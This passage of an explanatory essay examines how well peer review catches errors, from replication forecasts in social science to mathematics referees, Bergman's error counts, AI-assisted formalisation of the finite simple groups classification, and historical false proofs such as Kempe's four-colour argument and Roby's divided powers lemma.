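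This simple rule also worked in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, where a prediction based only on p-values was right 76% of the time, against 69% for the final market price. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes in the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's next-generation social science programme* found little sign that 39 participants could predict the results of tests of 22 new hypotheses, for which they had no earlier p-values. With so few people and hypotheses, this is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the idea that forecasters mostly judge the strength of the original evidence.

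Computers have had mixed results in predicting which claims will replicate. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that SCORE's automated systems could not tell replicable claims from the others. A later public competition had better results. By its third round, in August 2026, 8 of 15 teams beat a forecast that gave every claim a 50% chance of replicating, according to Tyner, in *Predicting Replicability Challenge*. Of the claims that the teams' best models rated most likely to replicate, 61% did, compared with 29% of those rated least likely.

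#### What reviewers could have done with this judgement

The forecasts are better evidence against peer review than the replication failures are. Reviewers come from the same community as the forecasters and could see the p-value and sample size. A result with p = 0.04 from a small study of a surprising effect contains no error but is weak evidence, and a reviewer could have told the editor so. Journals instead treated 0.05 as a pass mark and published such results alongside much stronger ones.

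The average reviewer might not have done as well as the market. A market price combined the views of dozens of traders instead of two or three reviewers, and the traders had money at stake and knew how large the replication would be. They also had only one question to answer, while reviewers were also thinking about importance, clarity and missing references. Nobody recorded what the original reviewers of these papers would have predicted. Some of them may have had doubts but recommended publication anyway because the idea seemed interesting enough to share with other researchers.

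Even the forecasters were too optimistic. Across the 103 findings, the average market price implied that 63% would replicate, but only 49% did. In the classic psychology studies, forecasters expected 70% to replicate, and 57% did. Reviewers who shared this optimism would have let through many weak findings even if an editor had asked them directly whether the findings would replicate.

An editor who used such forecasts would also have to accept false alarms. In the pooled data, rejecting every finding with a p-value above 0.005 would have kept out most of the failures, but it would also have turned away roughly half of all the findings, and 28% of those rejected did replicate. About a quarter of the remaining findings would still have failed. An unfavorable forecast is a better reason to ask for a larger sample or a second experiment before publication than to reject the paper.

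## How do referees check proofs, and how many errors get through?

A mathematics referee could in principle catch every error in a proof by reading it, because a proof doesn't rest on raw data or analyses that the paper might leave out. Referees still miss many errors, partly because they seldom read every line. The best figures come from one algebraist's reviews of published papers in his field. He found errors in a third of the papers and a false result in about one in eight.

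### What referees read closely

When Greiffenhagen asked editors how they check a paper, many began by saying that they don't read it line by line. They first look for the outline of the argument, then for the few places where the argument needs something new. Experts on a well-known problem already know where the difficulty is, and one editor talked of opening a 70-page paper at page 37 for that reason.

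Referees read the steps in between more lightly or not at all. They usually accept a step if they recognise a standard technique and can imagine carrying it out. One interviewee had recently refereed a 34-page paper, found the first part excellent, and "simply believed the second part because it was very plausible".

Referees slow down when something looks wrong, such as a lemma (a smaller result used on the way to a theorem) that doesn't fit what they know from other papers, a theorem that seems too strong for the methods behind it, or writing that suddenly becomes careless. They have little reason to stop at an error in a routine-looking step towards a theorem that everyone expects to be true. One editor thought the hardest papers were technical ones by very good mathematicians, with statements that everybody believes and proofs that fail "in a really deep and subtle way". Reviewers in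 medicine and psychology seem to ration their attention in a similar way, with the same weakness.

Most mathematics referees know who wrote the paper, and they check well-known authors' work less carefully. They check more closely when an expert moves into a new area, or when the author is a recent PhD or has a reputation for sloppy papers. One editor defended the difference as the only way to keep the system going, since refereeing every paper as strictly as a beginner's would be impossible.

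A referee may also distrust a proof too much to check it. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026), a forensic psychiatrist with no mathematical track record, describes submitting a long proof that no 3 × 3 magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. The reviewer did not look for an error, saying that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain one that is hard to find, and suggested formalising the argument in Lean. Fukui did so and found that the manuscript had never proved a claim the whole argument depended on. The reviewer was right to doubt the proof, but would have sent the same reply to an unknown author with a correct one.

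Referees also disagree about how much they should check. Greiffenhagen cites a survey of 13 editors in which only half expected referees to check all the details of a proof, and about half thought referees did this job well. In another survey, 54 mathematicians differed over whether they check every detail or trust certain authors.

Several of Greiffenhagen's interviewees thought that lower-ranked journals have lower refereeing standards. "As you go down in journals, I don't think they referee," one said, laughing. Another pointed out that weaker journals often ask people who get fewer requests and so have more time, which can make the refereeing better. About three quarters of the ranked journals mentioned in the interviews were in the top two of four categories, so this account probably describes more careful refereeing than is typical. It is also based mostly on what editors said. Greiffenhagen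 read about 100 technical reports but didn't watch anyone read a proof.

### Mistakes and gaps

According to Greiffenhagen, referees very rarely find a mistake that invalidates a result. That could mean few submissions contain one, or that referees miss most of them, and the interviews can't show which. Referees do find plenty of trivial mistakes, and some reports end with several pages of them.

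More often, a referee can't see how the author got from one line to the next. The gap may be in the proof or in the referee's knowledge, and many referees admit this in their reports. "I don't know how serious it is," one wrote. Authors can usually supply the missing argument, but some discover a problem they had never considered and withdraw the paper. Other objections are false alarms. One referee, reading a revised version, could no longer see why a step had seemed doubtful.

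Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is the best-known case of a referee finding a real gap. Two referees spent a summer on the proof, and one of them, Nick Katz, often emailed Wiles questions. Wiles answered them easily until one exposed a fundamental flaw. Katz had attended Wiles's lectures on the proof without noticing the flaw. Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired the argument about a year later. Fukui calls the circumstances exceptional, because the best possible experts were reading the most important result in decades. An ordinary referee who works alone for eight to ten hours may never find such a flaw.

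A dispute over a gap can also go on indefinitely if the referee can't identify a mistake but remains unconvinced. One interviewee had worked with a colleague for several weeks on a paper that neither of them believed, and they still hadn't found an error. The most famous dispute of this kind concerns Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the *abc* conjecture, a problem in number theory. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix said it contained a gap that no small change could repair, but Mochizuki rejected their reading. His own institute's journal published the proof in 2021, after a committee that excluded him decided to accept it, but the mathematical community has not accepted the proof.

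### What acceptance certifies

Few editors would say that an accepted paper is certainly correct. Editors told Greiffenhagen that acceptance "adds a bit of certainty" or makes a result "pretty plausible". One held the author 100% responsible for correctness and the referee 85%, knowing that these add up to more than 100%.

Editors can't always tell how thoroughly an accepted paper was checked. Some referees certify that everything is correct. Others add "I think", or say that they are comfortable with the overall structure but did not check everything. A report may cover only the first half of the paper. An editor who has already kept the author waiting for months may not want to start again with a new referee, and one editor admitted to usually publishing such papers "grudgingly".

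Some journals refuse papers that depend on a result not yet published or accepted, so one referee's approval can allow other people to build on a proof. One editor recalled a PhD student explaining a nearly finished thesis at the blackboard. The student had checked every computation, but the result could not be true, and the mistake was in somebody else's published paper.

Mathematicians usually find errors by trying to use a result or to prove it another way. Greiffenhagen's interviewees thought that authors find more errors in their own papers than anyone else does. One interviewee had to withdraw a paper from *Inventiones Mathematicae*, a leading journal, after reading the final page proofs and finding a serious mistake that the referee had missed.

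### Do mathematicians agree on whether a proof is valid?

Experiments on how mathematicians judge proofs have mostly used short, elementary arguments, where disagreement should be least likely. In *How Mathematicians Determine If an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, Weber (2008) watched eight mathematicians judge several purported proofs and asked them how they had decided. The mathematicians sometimes reconstructed a step rigorously, but they also relied on informal reasoning or tried a few examples to see whether a claim held.

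*Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) tracked the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 undergraduates. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more than the students did, presumably to work out why one line followed from another. The mathematicians still disagreed about whether some short proofs were valid.

With only 12 people, this might have been an accident. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) therefore asked 109 research mathematicians about a single argument from undergraduate calculus, in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*. The argument derives the integral of 1/x from the rule for other powers. For any k except −1, the rule can be written as

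∫ xᵏ dx = (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1) / (k + 1) + c

As k approaches −1, the left side appears to become the integral of 1/x, and the fraction on the right approaches ln x. The conclusion is true, but the argument relies on the unstated assumption that the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit, which is false for some functions.

Roughly a quarter of the mathematicians accepted the proof and the rest rejected it. At that ratio, two chosen at random would disagree nearly 40% of the time. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians. Most of those who accepted the proof still accepted it after seeing the objection, so they had not simply overlooked the missing step.

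The missing step takes a line or two to justify, because the exchange is allowed for these functions. The mathematicians could therefore disagree about how much an author may leave out without having to doubt the theorem. A referee who knows that the step works may not count it as a gap. But these mathematicians were judging an elementary argument out of context, and research papers have conventions about what readers in the field can supply. Specialists refereeing in their own area may agree more than these mathematicians did, though they also have much harder steps to judge.

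### Twelve referees and the Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the usual pyramid stack of oranges, which fills about 74%. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof consisting of some 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics*, perhaps the most prestigious journal in the field, gave it to a panel of twelve referees.

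Fukui reports that after years of work, the panel said it was only "99% certain", because it could not check all the computations. The journal published the main paper in 2005 with the referees' caveat. In 2003, while the review was stalled, Hales had started looking for another way to certify the proof. His project, Flyspeck, rewrote the whole argument for proof assistants and finished in August 2014. In *FORMATHEORIA*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the project at about 500,000 lines of code and about 20 work-years.

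The conjecture was true, so the panel was right to be nearly certain. One success can't show whether 99% was the right level of confidence, since a panel that was only 80% certain would most likely have been proved right too. Flyspeck also followed a revised plan of the proof, so it proved the theorem without checking every line the referees had read.

An ordinary referee who has read the key passages of a paper for a day or so may report that the proofs are correct. The Kepler referees checked far more and expressed less confidence, at least partly because they saw clearly what remained unchecked. An editor can't assume that a more confident report reflects more checking.

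### George Bergman's 84 reviews

The most often quoted figure for the share of published mathematics papers with errors is a third. It comes from Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who advocates a more structured way of writing proofs, and it rests on the work of one reader. George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, reviewed published papers for *Mathematical Reviews*, reading them carefully and reporting the errors he found. In 1993 Lamport found that 17 of the 51 reviews Bergman had written by then reported an error.

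Lamport later said in talks that about a third of refereed mathematics papers contain incorrect theorems. In *Errors in Proofs*, Lamport (2019) withdrew that statement, since he should have said incorrect proofs or theorems. By an error he meant an incorrect statement, in a proof or a result, that the author believed to be correct, which excludes typing mistakes. He also went back to the reviews and added the later ones, for a total of 84.

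| Bergman's reviews | Number | Reported an error | Reported a false result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 51 | 51 | 17 (33%) | 8 (16%) |
| Later reviews | 33 | 11 (33%) | 3 (9%) |
| All | 84 | 28 (33%) | 11 (13%) |

Anyone who repeats the old version of the claim therefore overstates the share of papers with false results by a factor of about 2.5.

Two of the eight false results in the first group were false because they relied on other papers in which Bergman had also found errors. A referee could have followed every new step in the proofs of these two results and found nothing wrong. To catch the errors, the referee would have had to check the cited results too, and a paper may cite dozens.

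Lamport took some comfort from getting the same count twice, about 25 years apart. The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because he couldn't decide about one review and recorded it as not reporting an error so that the total would match the original 17. He also noticed that two of the supposedly error-free papers existed only to correct errors from Bergman's earlier reviews. Without them, the share in the first group is 17 out of 49, or 35%. Neither point changes the result much.

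A bigger problem is that the 84 papers were not a random sample of the literature. Even if they had been, the true share with errors could plausibly lie anywhere between 24% and 44%, and the share with false results between 7% and 22%. All the papers were in Bergman's own area, mainly the theory of rings (systems in which one can add and multiply). Lamport saw no reason to expect other fields to be very different, but that is only an impression. Bergman may also have missed errors, which would make the true share higher.

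Greiffenhagen's interviewees mostly thought that serious mistakes in published papers are rare. Lamport's figure of one paper in eight seems to conflict with this, but he counted any false result, even a minor corollary. The editors were also thinking of mistakes that had come to light, and they tended to remember cases from famous journals. They may never hear of a false result in a paper with few readers.

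### Errors that never become corrections

Joseph Grcar studied published corrections in 2013. According to Fukui's summary, he found that mathematics journals publish very few corrections, though mathematics is not notably freer of error than other fields. A low correction rate would suggest few errors only if mathematicians normally announced the errors they found, and there is good evidence that they don't.

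Some public corrections are hard to find, and anyone who counted corrections in journals would miss them. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026), the number theorist Kevin Buzzard describes a very senior colleague who usually puts the errata to each paper at the end of the next one. Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues (2022) keep a list of errors in their own books, *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, and name 18 mathematicians among those who found them.

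No one is responsible for checking the papers that cite a flawed proof, either. One participant in the same Lean discussion found that a paper with an incomplete proof had more than 100 citations and asked who was supposed to check whether the citing papers were affected, and another replied, "I fear 'nobody'."

AI systems have made it easier to look for such errors. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used them to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interested him. The AI flagged a mistake in five papers, and he confirmed all five. One was a 2023 paper of his own, where a proof misdescribed certain functions, though the theorem still seems to hold. His co-author had noticed the mistake a few months earlier, but the published proof remained uncorrected. In some of the other four papers, the AI found counterexamples to theorems as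 stated.

Castillo-Ramirez found mistakes in 8% to 21% of the papers, if "a few dozen" means 24 to 60. This is a minimum, because the AI may have missed some. The sample also wasn't random, since he chose the papers and had long doubted the calculation in his own. Still, all five of the AI's flags were confirmed, which is a good result for a checker. He points out that a reader can confirm a specific counterexample in minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

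### Forty years inside the enormous theorem

In October 2026 the AI company Axiom Math produced the most thorough check so far of a large body of published mathematics, the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and all finite groups are built from simple ones. The classification lists every finite simple group. Its proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by some 100 mathematicians, so no referee ever read all of it.

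Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which rewrote the proof of the classification of finite simple groups in Lean in 24 days. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 715 papers and books that the formal version draws on. For Lean to accept the proof, the agents had to deal with every false or missing step in the arguments they followed.

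Accounts differ on how serious the errors Axiom found were. Bernstein, in *Proof errors*, a running list of mistakes in published proofs, credits Axiom with counterexamples to more than 30 published claims. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes most of the problems as minor, such as typing errors, errors in tables and dropped hypotheses, and counts 34 "noteworthy deviations" that needed to be resolved. Самойлова (2026), in *ИИ-агенты Axiom Math формализовали доказательство самой длинной теоремы в истории математики*, reports only that the 34 include claims with counterexamples.

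A statement that has a counterexample may need only a small repair. Suppose an author writes that every prime number is odd. The number 2 is a counterexample, and the repair is to write "every prime number greater than 2 is odd". A later argument that never uses the prime 2 is unaffected. How serious an error is depends on how much of the later proof relied on the false part, so the number of counterexamples alone does not show how serious the errors were.

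机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a Chinese press report, describes two cases where the later proof did rely on the false statement. One is in Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith's 1,221-page work of 2004, which had filled a well-known gap in the classification. A lemma states that two quantities are equal, but the agents found a group for which one quantity is 1 when the equation requires it to be 2. Replacing the equality with an inequality made the lemma true, but a later argument had used the equality, so the team had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the affected cases.

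The more serious case was John Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important tool in the classification. The theorem classifies unbalanced groups, which *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) defines as follows. An involution is an element t of a group G that has no effect when applied twice, and its centraliser C(t) is the set of elements that commute with it. O(G) is the largest normal subgroup of G with an odd number of elements, where a subgroup N is normal if gNg⁻¹ = N for every g in G. The group G is unbalanced if O(C(t)) is not contained in O(G) for some involution t.

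Walter worked with a restricted family of simple groups. He assumed that the simple pieces of certain centralisers in these groups always belong to the family too. PSL₂(49), a group of 2 × 2 matrices with entries from a number system of 49 elements, is a counterexample. It is in the family, but its number system has a symmetry that fixes only 7 elements. The matrices that this symmetry leaves unchanged lead to the smaller group PSL₂(7), which is not in the family.

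The theorem is true, but for forty years its published proof, on which the whole classification relied, contained a false step. To repair it, Axiom consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification, and used an idea that Solomon had published in 1976. The agents completed the repair by proving a new theorem about groups. Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter route using older methods.

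The 34 noteworthy deviations in 15,000 pages come to about one every 440 pages. This low rate should not be applied to ordinary papers, most of which never get as much attention as these articles did. Specialists had worked with the articles for decades and had already repaired other holes, including the one that Aschbacher and Smith closed and a case that Nie and colleagues say Koichiro Harada and Solomon later restored.

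### Do most theorems survive?

Mathematicians often respond to figures like Bergman's by saying that most errors can be repaired and most theorems turn out to be true anyway. For example, one of Greiffenhagen's interviewees withdrew his *Inventiones* paper because of a mistake that "killed the paper", but somebody else proved the result two years later.

The classification is the best evidence for this defence. Its proof has needed substantial repairs several times since Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was complete, but none of them changed the list of groups. Unlike most results, this theorem is so central that many people use it, and some of them would probably have run into a contradiction if it were false. Mathematicians also had good reasons to believe the list before they had a complete proof of it.

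For ordinary papers, Bergman's reviews support a weaker version of the claim that most theorems survive. Of the 28 reviews that reported an error, 11 (39%) reported a false result and 17 (61%) did not. The claim is therefore fair for all 84 papers together, but not for the papers with errors. Even the 61% may be too high, because when a reviewer finds a hole in a proof but no counterexample, the theorem may still be false without anyone having noticed.

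Some theorems stay in this uncertain state after the author gives up on the proof. Bernstein's list includes a theorem that appeared in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 1999. Semyon Alesker retracted it in 2007, writing, "We do not know if Theorem A is true". Daniel Biss and Benson Farb retracted a 2005 theorem from *Inventiones* and said it should be considered an open problem. The defence doesn't cover such cases, which so far are neither repairable errors nor false theorems.

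Failed proofs can also do damage outside mathematics. A proof published in 2004 was supposed to show that OCB2, a method for encrypting and authenticating messages, was secure. OCB2 became an international standard. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found an error in the proof and presented practical attacks. Bernstein collects only failures, so his list can't show how common such cases are, but they are not confined to the distant past or to weak journals.

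Repairable errors also vary widely in how much work they take to fix. Adding a forgotten hypothesis may take a minute, while replacing Walter's argument took experts, AI agents and a new 35-page paper. Even a small slip can have serious consequences. A sign error led to the retraction of three of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

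Theorems may hold up better than their proofs because referees ask whether a result fits what they already know, which tests the theorem better than the argument for it. A false theorem has a fair chance of contradicting something familiar, but a true theorem won't, even if its proof is invalid. If so, referees filter out false theorems more effectively than invalid proofs, which would roughly match what Bergman found in the literature. This is only a guess, because nobody knows which errors the referees of those papers had already caught.

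The defence is somewhat reassuring to a reader who only wants to use a theorem, although one paper in eight with a false result is still a lot. It is much less reassuring to an editor who wants to know whether referees catch errors, because Walter's referees missed a false step whether or not the theorem was true.

### Why nobody knows the overall rate

Measuring how often published proofs are wrong would require a thorough check of a random sample of papers from all of mathematics. Instead, Bergman read papers in his specialty, Castillo-Ramirez chose what interested him, and Axiom worked through the background to a single theorem. Other well-known numbers are even weaker evidence. Greiffenhagen quotes a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews* who said, "somewhat in jest", that half of all mathematics papers are flawed. A 1935 catalogue lists 500 errors by 330 mathematicians, but not the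 number of papers its compiler searched.

The error rate may also vary a lot between areas. Bernstein's list mentions Daniel Litt's account of an attempt to prove a conjecture, which ran into a series of recently published papers that were wrong. If a few areas are like this and others have a very reliable literature, an average rate would not describe either kind.

Even with a perfect sample, researchers would have to decide what counts as an error. The 109 mathematicians who judged the calculus proof would not have agreed on whether to count it. Reporting separate rates for false main theorems, false lemmas and missing steps would at least stop people from confusing them, as Lamport did in his talks. Researchers would still need a rule for steps that one specialist considers obvious and another can't follow.

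As with AI papers, the error rate in published proofs would not show what share of errors referees catch, because that also depends on how many submissions had errors. Suppose a third of published papers contain an error and authors repair every paper in which a referee finds one. If half of all submissions were flawed, the referees caught a third of the flawed papers. If 80% were flawed, they caught 58%. Nobody has reliable figures for how many submissions are flawed, and mathematics seems to have no counterpart to the *BMJ*'s experiments with planted errors.

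## How did false proofs stay accepted for decades?

A false proof can stay accepted for decades because most people who use a theorem never work through its proof. Alfred Bray Kempe's false proof of the four-colour theorem was accepted for only 11 years, but it is a good first example because its argument and its error are easy to follow.

### Kempe's two swaps

The four-colour theorem is the result that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries that share a border have different colours. *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem* (Sipka, 2002) traces the question to 1852. Interest had faded by 1878, when Arthur Cayley asked the London Mathematical Society whether anyone had proved it. Kempe, a London barrister and former student of Cayley's, published a proof the next year.

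Kempe knew that every map has a country with five or fewer neighbours. He removed such a country, X, coloured the rest of the map, and put X back. If X's neighbours used only three colours, he could give X the fourth. Otherwise, he had to recolour part of the map to free a colour for X.

For this he invented what mathematicians now call a Kempe chain. A blue–green chain consists of all the countries you can reach from a blue country by crossing borders only into blue or green countries. If you swap the two colours throughout the chain, the map is still correctly coloured. Neighbours within the chain still have different colours, and every country bordering the chain is red or yellow, since a blue or green one would belong to the chain.

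When X has four neighbours, swapping the colours in one chain is enough to free a colour for X. Suppose the neighbours, in order around X, are A (red), B (blue), C (green) and D (yellow). If the red–green chain from A doesn't reach C, swapping its colours turns A green and frees red. If the chain does reach C, it forms a ring with X that separates B from D. The blue–yellow chain from B can't cross that ring to reach D, so swapping its colours turns B yellow and frees blue.

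If X has five neighbours, one colour appears twice. Suppose A is red, B blue, C yellow, D green and E blue. If the red–yellow chain from A doesn't reach C, or the red–green chain from A doesn't reach D, a single swap frees red as before. If both chains do, they form two rings, one cutting B off from D and E and the other cutting E off from B and C. Kempe therefore swapped the blue–green chain from B to turn B green, and the blue–yellow chain from E to turn E yellow, which would leave blue free for X.

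Either swap is safe by itself, but Kempe justified both from the original colouring, and the first swap can break the ring that makes the second one work. A map of nine countries is enough to show this, with X in the middle, A to E around it, and Y, Z and W further out.

| Country | Neighbours | Start | After B's swap | Then E's swap | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X, B, E, Y, Z | red | red | red | red |
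| B | X, A, C, Y | blue | green | green | green |
| C | X, B, D, Y, W | yellow | yellow | blue | yellow |
| D | X, C, E, Z, W | green | green | green | green |
| E | X, A, D, Z | blue | blue | yellow | yellow |
| Y | A, B, C, Z, W | green | blue | yellow | blue |
| Z | A, D, E, Y, W | yellow | yellow | blue | blue |
| W | C, D, Y, Z | red | red | red | red |

At the start, a red–yellow chain runs from A through Z and W to C, and a red–green chain runs from A through Y and W to D, so this case needs two swaps. The blue–green chain from B contains only B and Y, so the first swap turns B green and Y blue. Recolouring Y breaks the red–green ring around E, and the blue–yellow chain from E now runs through Z and Y to C. The second swap turns E yellow, as Kempe wanted, but it also turns C blue, so X still touches all four colours.

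Making both swaps at once doesn't help, since Y and Z both turn blue and they share a border. Starting with E fails too, because the chain from B then reaches D.

The map is easy to colour with four colours: X and Z blue, A and C red, D and Y yellow, and B, E and W green. The example shows that Kempe's method fails, but it doesn't disprove the theorem. The same is true of the map that Percy Heawood published in 1890. Heawood wrote that "either transposition prevents the other from being of any avail". Kempe tried to repair the proof but couldn't.

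Sipka suggests two reasons why nobody noticed the flaw in Kempe's proof for 11 years. The paper is almost all prose, which makes it hard to check, and its 16 diagrams are simple and mostly illustrate definitions. Kempe never worked through a realistic map, but doing so might not have helped, because the two color swaps don't always interfere with each other. Sipka gives a map of the difficult type on which they work exactly as Kempe expected, so a reader who tested that map would have been reassured.

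Heawood used the argument to prove a weaker theorem, that five colours are always enough. If X's five neighbours use four colours or fewer, X can take an unused one. If they use all five, each colour appears only once, and the single swap from the four-neighbour case frees one for X.

Kempe's chains also remained in use. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used them in 1976 in the first correct proof of the four-colour theorem, which relied on a computer to check nearly two thousand configurations. Rutherford (2026) notes in *The Four Colour Theorem at Fifty* that the parts Appel and Haken checked by hand contained more errors than the parts the computer checked, though all the errors could be fixed. Georges Gonthier formalised a proof of the theorem in a proof assistant in 2005.

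Peter Tait published another accepted proof in 1880, and like Kempe's, it stood for 11 years, according to *Some instructive mathematical errors* (Brent, 2021). So for most of the 1880s, anyone who doubted the theorem could have consulted two independent published proofs that were both wrong.

### Two more true theorems

Dehn's lemma concerns a loop in three-dimensional space that is the edge of a disc. The disc may pass through itself, but not near the edge. The lemma says that the loop is then also the edge of a disc that doesn't pass through itself. Topologists use it to recognise when a knot isn't really knotted. Max Dehn published a proof in 1910, in which he removed the self-crossings by cutting the disc along them and rejoining the pieces. In 1929 Hellmuth Kneser found that this procedure doesn't deal with every way a disc can cross itself. Christos Papakyriakopoulos proved the lemma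 in 1957 by a different construction.

The geometer David Mumford cites Dehn's lemma as evidence that whole communities of mathematicians "can and do fool themselves about what is a proof". His other example is the hard Lefschetz theorem, a result about the shape of algebraic surfaces that won Solomon Lefschetz a prize in the 1920s. People realised only slowly that nobody could understand the proof. William Hodge proved the theorem by other methods in the 1940s, and Mumford remembers a 1950s seminar that tried to read the original proof and gave up. Unlike in Kempe's case, no one could point to a false step. Mumford's account is from memory and misdates Dehn's proof to the 1930s, some twenty years too late, so the details about Lefschetz may be approximate too.

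The longest-lived error here is in work by Norbert Roby on divided powers. These are substitutes for the expressions xⁿ/n! in number systems where dividing by n! may be impossible. The substitutes have to obey the same rules as the originals. For example,

(xᵐ/m!) · (xⁿ/n!) = [(m+n)! / (m! n!)] · xᵐ⁺ⁿ/(m+n)!

The number in square brackets is always whole, so the rule still makes sense when x⁽ⁿ⁾ is just a symbol and there is no division. Roby constructed the most general algebra with such operations. The hard part was showing that the operations exist on it, and Lemma 8, which he used for this, seems to be false.

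Antoine Chambert-Loir found the error by accident in 2024 while translating old proofs into a computer language for a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Wheeler's (2024) mailing-list summary of a *New Scientist* report. The error posed little threat to the theorem itself. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025), in *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra*, point out that Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus had already sketched a proof that avoids the mistake. They date Roby's construction to 1965, which would make the error 59 years old when it was found, but Bernstein's list of proof errors dates the paper to 1976.

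Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández say that number theorists usually treat these constructions as black boxes and that the full details take up more than 100 pages, which helps explain how the lemma lasted. The theorem was also true, so nobody who used it got a wrong answer that might have sent them back to the proof. In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, building partly on that project's work.

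### Baker's argument

Noel Baker's theorem of 1970 is an intermediate case, because his argument can't be repaired but his conclusion may still be true. Baker claimed that a transcendental entire function can't have two separate completely invariant regions. A transcendental entire function is one that is given by a power series that converges everywhere and is not a polynomial, such as f(z) = eᶻ + z. A region of the plane is completely invariant under f if f sends every point in the region to a point in the region, and every point outside it to a point outside it.

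Baker argued by contradiction. He supposed there were two such regions, G₁ and G₂, neither with holes, and drew a line from a point in G₁ to a point in G₂. Because f takes the same values in many places, he could choose the line so that f maps two separate curves onto it. He then joined the curves at one end by a path that f sends into G₁, and at the other end by a path that f sends into G₂. After some trimming, the curves and paths formed a closed four-sided figure. He claimed that f would have to stretch the inside of this figure out to infinity, which is impossible because the figure is finite.

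In 2016 Julien Duval noticed that f doesn't have to do this. A region without holes can still be long and curved. If G₂ curls around the end of the line in G₁ and crosses the line again, the image of the figure can stay finite.

Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith (2018), in *On connected preimages of simply-connected domains under entire functions*, showed that a few more lines wouldn't fill this gap. Baker's argument uses only one property of the two regions, that the points that f sends into each region form a single connected piece. If the argument were valid, it would show that two separate regions can't both have this property, but for eᶻ + z there are infinitely many separate regions that have it and have no holes. These regions aren't completely invariant, so they don't refute Baker's theorem, but a correct proof would have to use what happens when f is applied repeatedly.

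Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith proved Baker's theorem under various extra conditions and described the general question as open. Domínguez offered a new proof the same year in *A complementary proof of Baker's theorem of completely invariant components* (2018).

Other mathematicians cited Baker's theorem and reused his argument to prove extensions of it, so the flaw spread to their papers. One of these extensions was a 1992 lemma by Alexandre Eremenko and Mikhail Lyubich, whose proof also can't be repaired. The mathematicians who reused the argument must have read it closely enough to adapt it, but they still didn't see the problem. The argument fails for intricate regions that are built in infinitely many stages and look nothing like the simple shapes anyone would draw to follow the proof.

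### Three false theorems

In 1961 Jan-Erik Roos published a theorem that extends a familiar fact about groups. Take a sequence of commutative groups M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, with a map f from each group to the one before it. Given elements a₁, a₂, a₃, …, one in each group, look for elements x₁, x₂, x₃, … such that

xₙ − f(xₙ₊₁) = aₙ for every n.

These equations are easy to solve if every map is onto, meaning that it reaches every element of its target. We can choose any x₁, then choose x₂ so that f(x₂) = x₁ − a₁, and continue forever. An object called lim¹ measures how far such equations are from being solvable. It is zero here, and also under a somewhat weaker assumption called the Mittag-Leffler condition.

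Roos claimed the same for a large class of abelian categories. These are systems of objects and maps that behave much like commutative groups, except that the objects needn't have elements. The proof for groups depends on choosing elements one after another, so it doesn't carry over directly. In 2002, 41 years after Roos's result, Amnon Neeman published a counterexample to it. He wrote that the result was one "many people since have known and used". Roos later proved a corrected version with an extra hypothesis, which is satisfied by most categories mathematicians work with. That probably explains why so many people could use the false theorem without running into trouble.

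Michael Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky tried to prove Alexander Grothendieck's idea that algebraic objects called ∞-groupoids can describe every shape up to continuous deformation. An ∞-groupoid records a shape's points, the paths between points, the deformations between paths, and so on without end. If you follow three paths in a row, grouping them differently changes only your speed along each part, so the results can be deformed into each other but are not identical. Kapranov and Voevodsky used a version in which rules such as "grouping makes no difference" hold exactly. In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that this version is too rigid to describe even the surface of an ordinary ball. Grothendieck's idea survives in versions with looser rules.

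In *Univalent Foundations*, a lecture about why he turned to computer-checked proofs, Voevodsky (2014) says that despite Simpson's counterexample, he was sure until the autumn of 2013 that his theorem with Kapranov was right. The two had thought of a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Simpson couldn't show which step of their proof was wrong, so other mathematicians had a proof and a counterexample that contradicted each other, and no easy way to tell which contained the mistake. They stopped using the theorem, but Voevodsky recalls that nobody challenged him about it. For 15 years, a reader could have found the theorem in print without learning that specialists avoided it.

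The last false theorem is the one behind OCB2, the encryption method mentioned earlier. In 2004, Phillip Rogaway claimed to prove that breaking OCB2 was essentially as hard as breaking the cipher it was built on. In *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019) trace the error to how OCB2 uses one of its components. The component is secure only when used under certain restrictions, which OCB2 doesn't always follow. Someone who checked the component by itself would have found nothing wrong.

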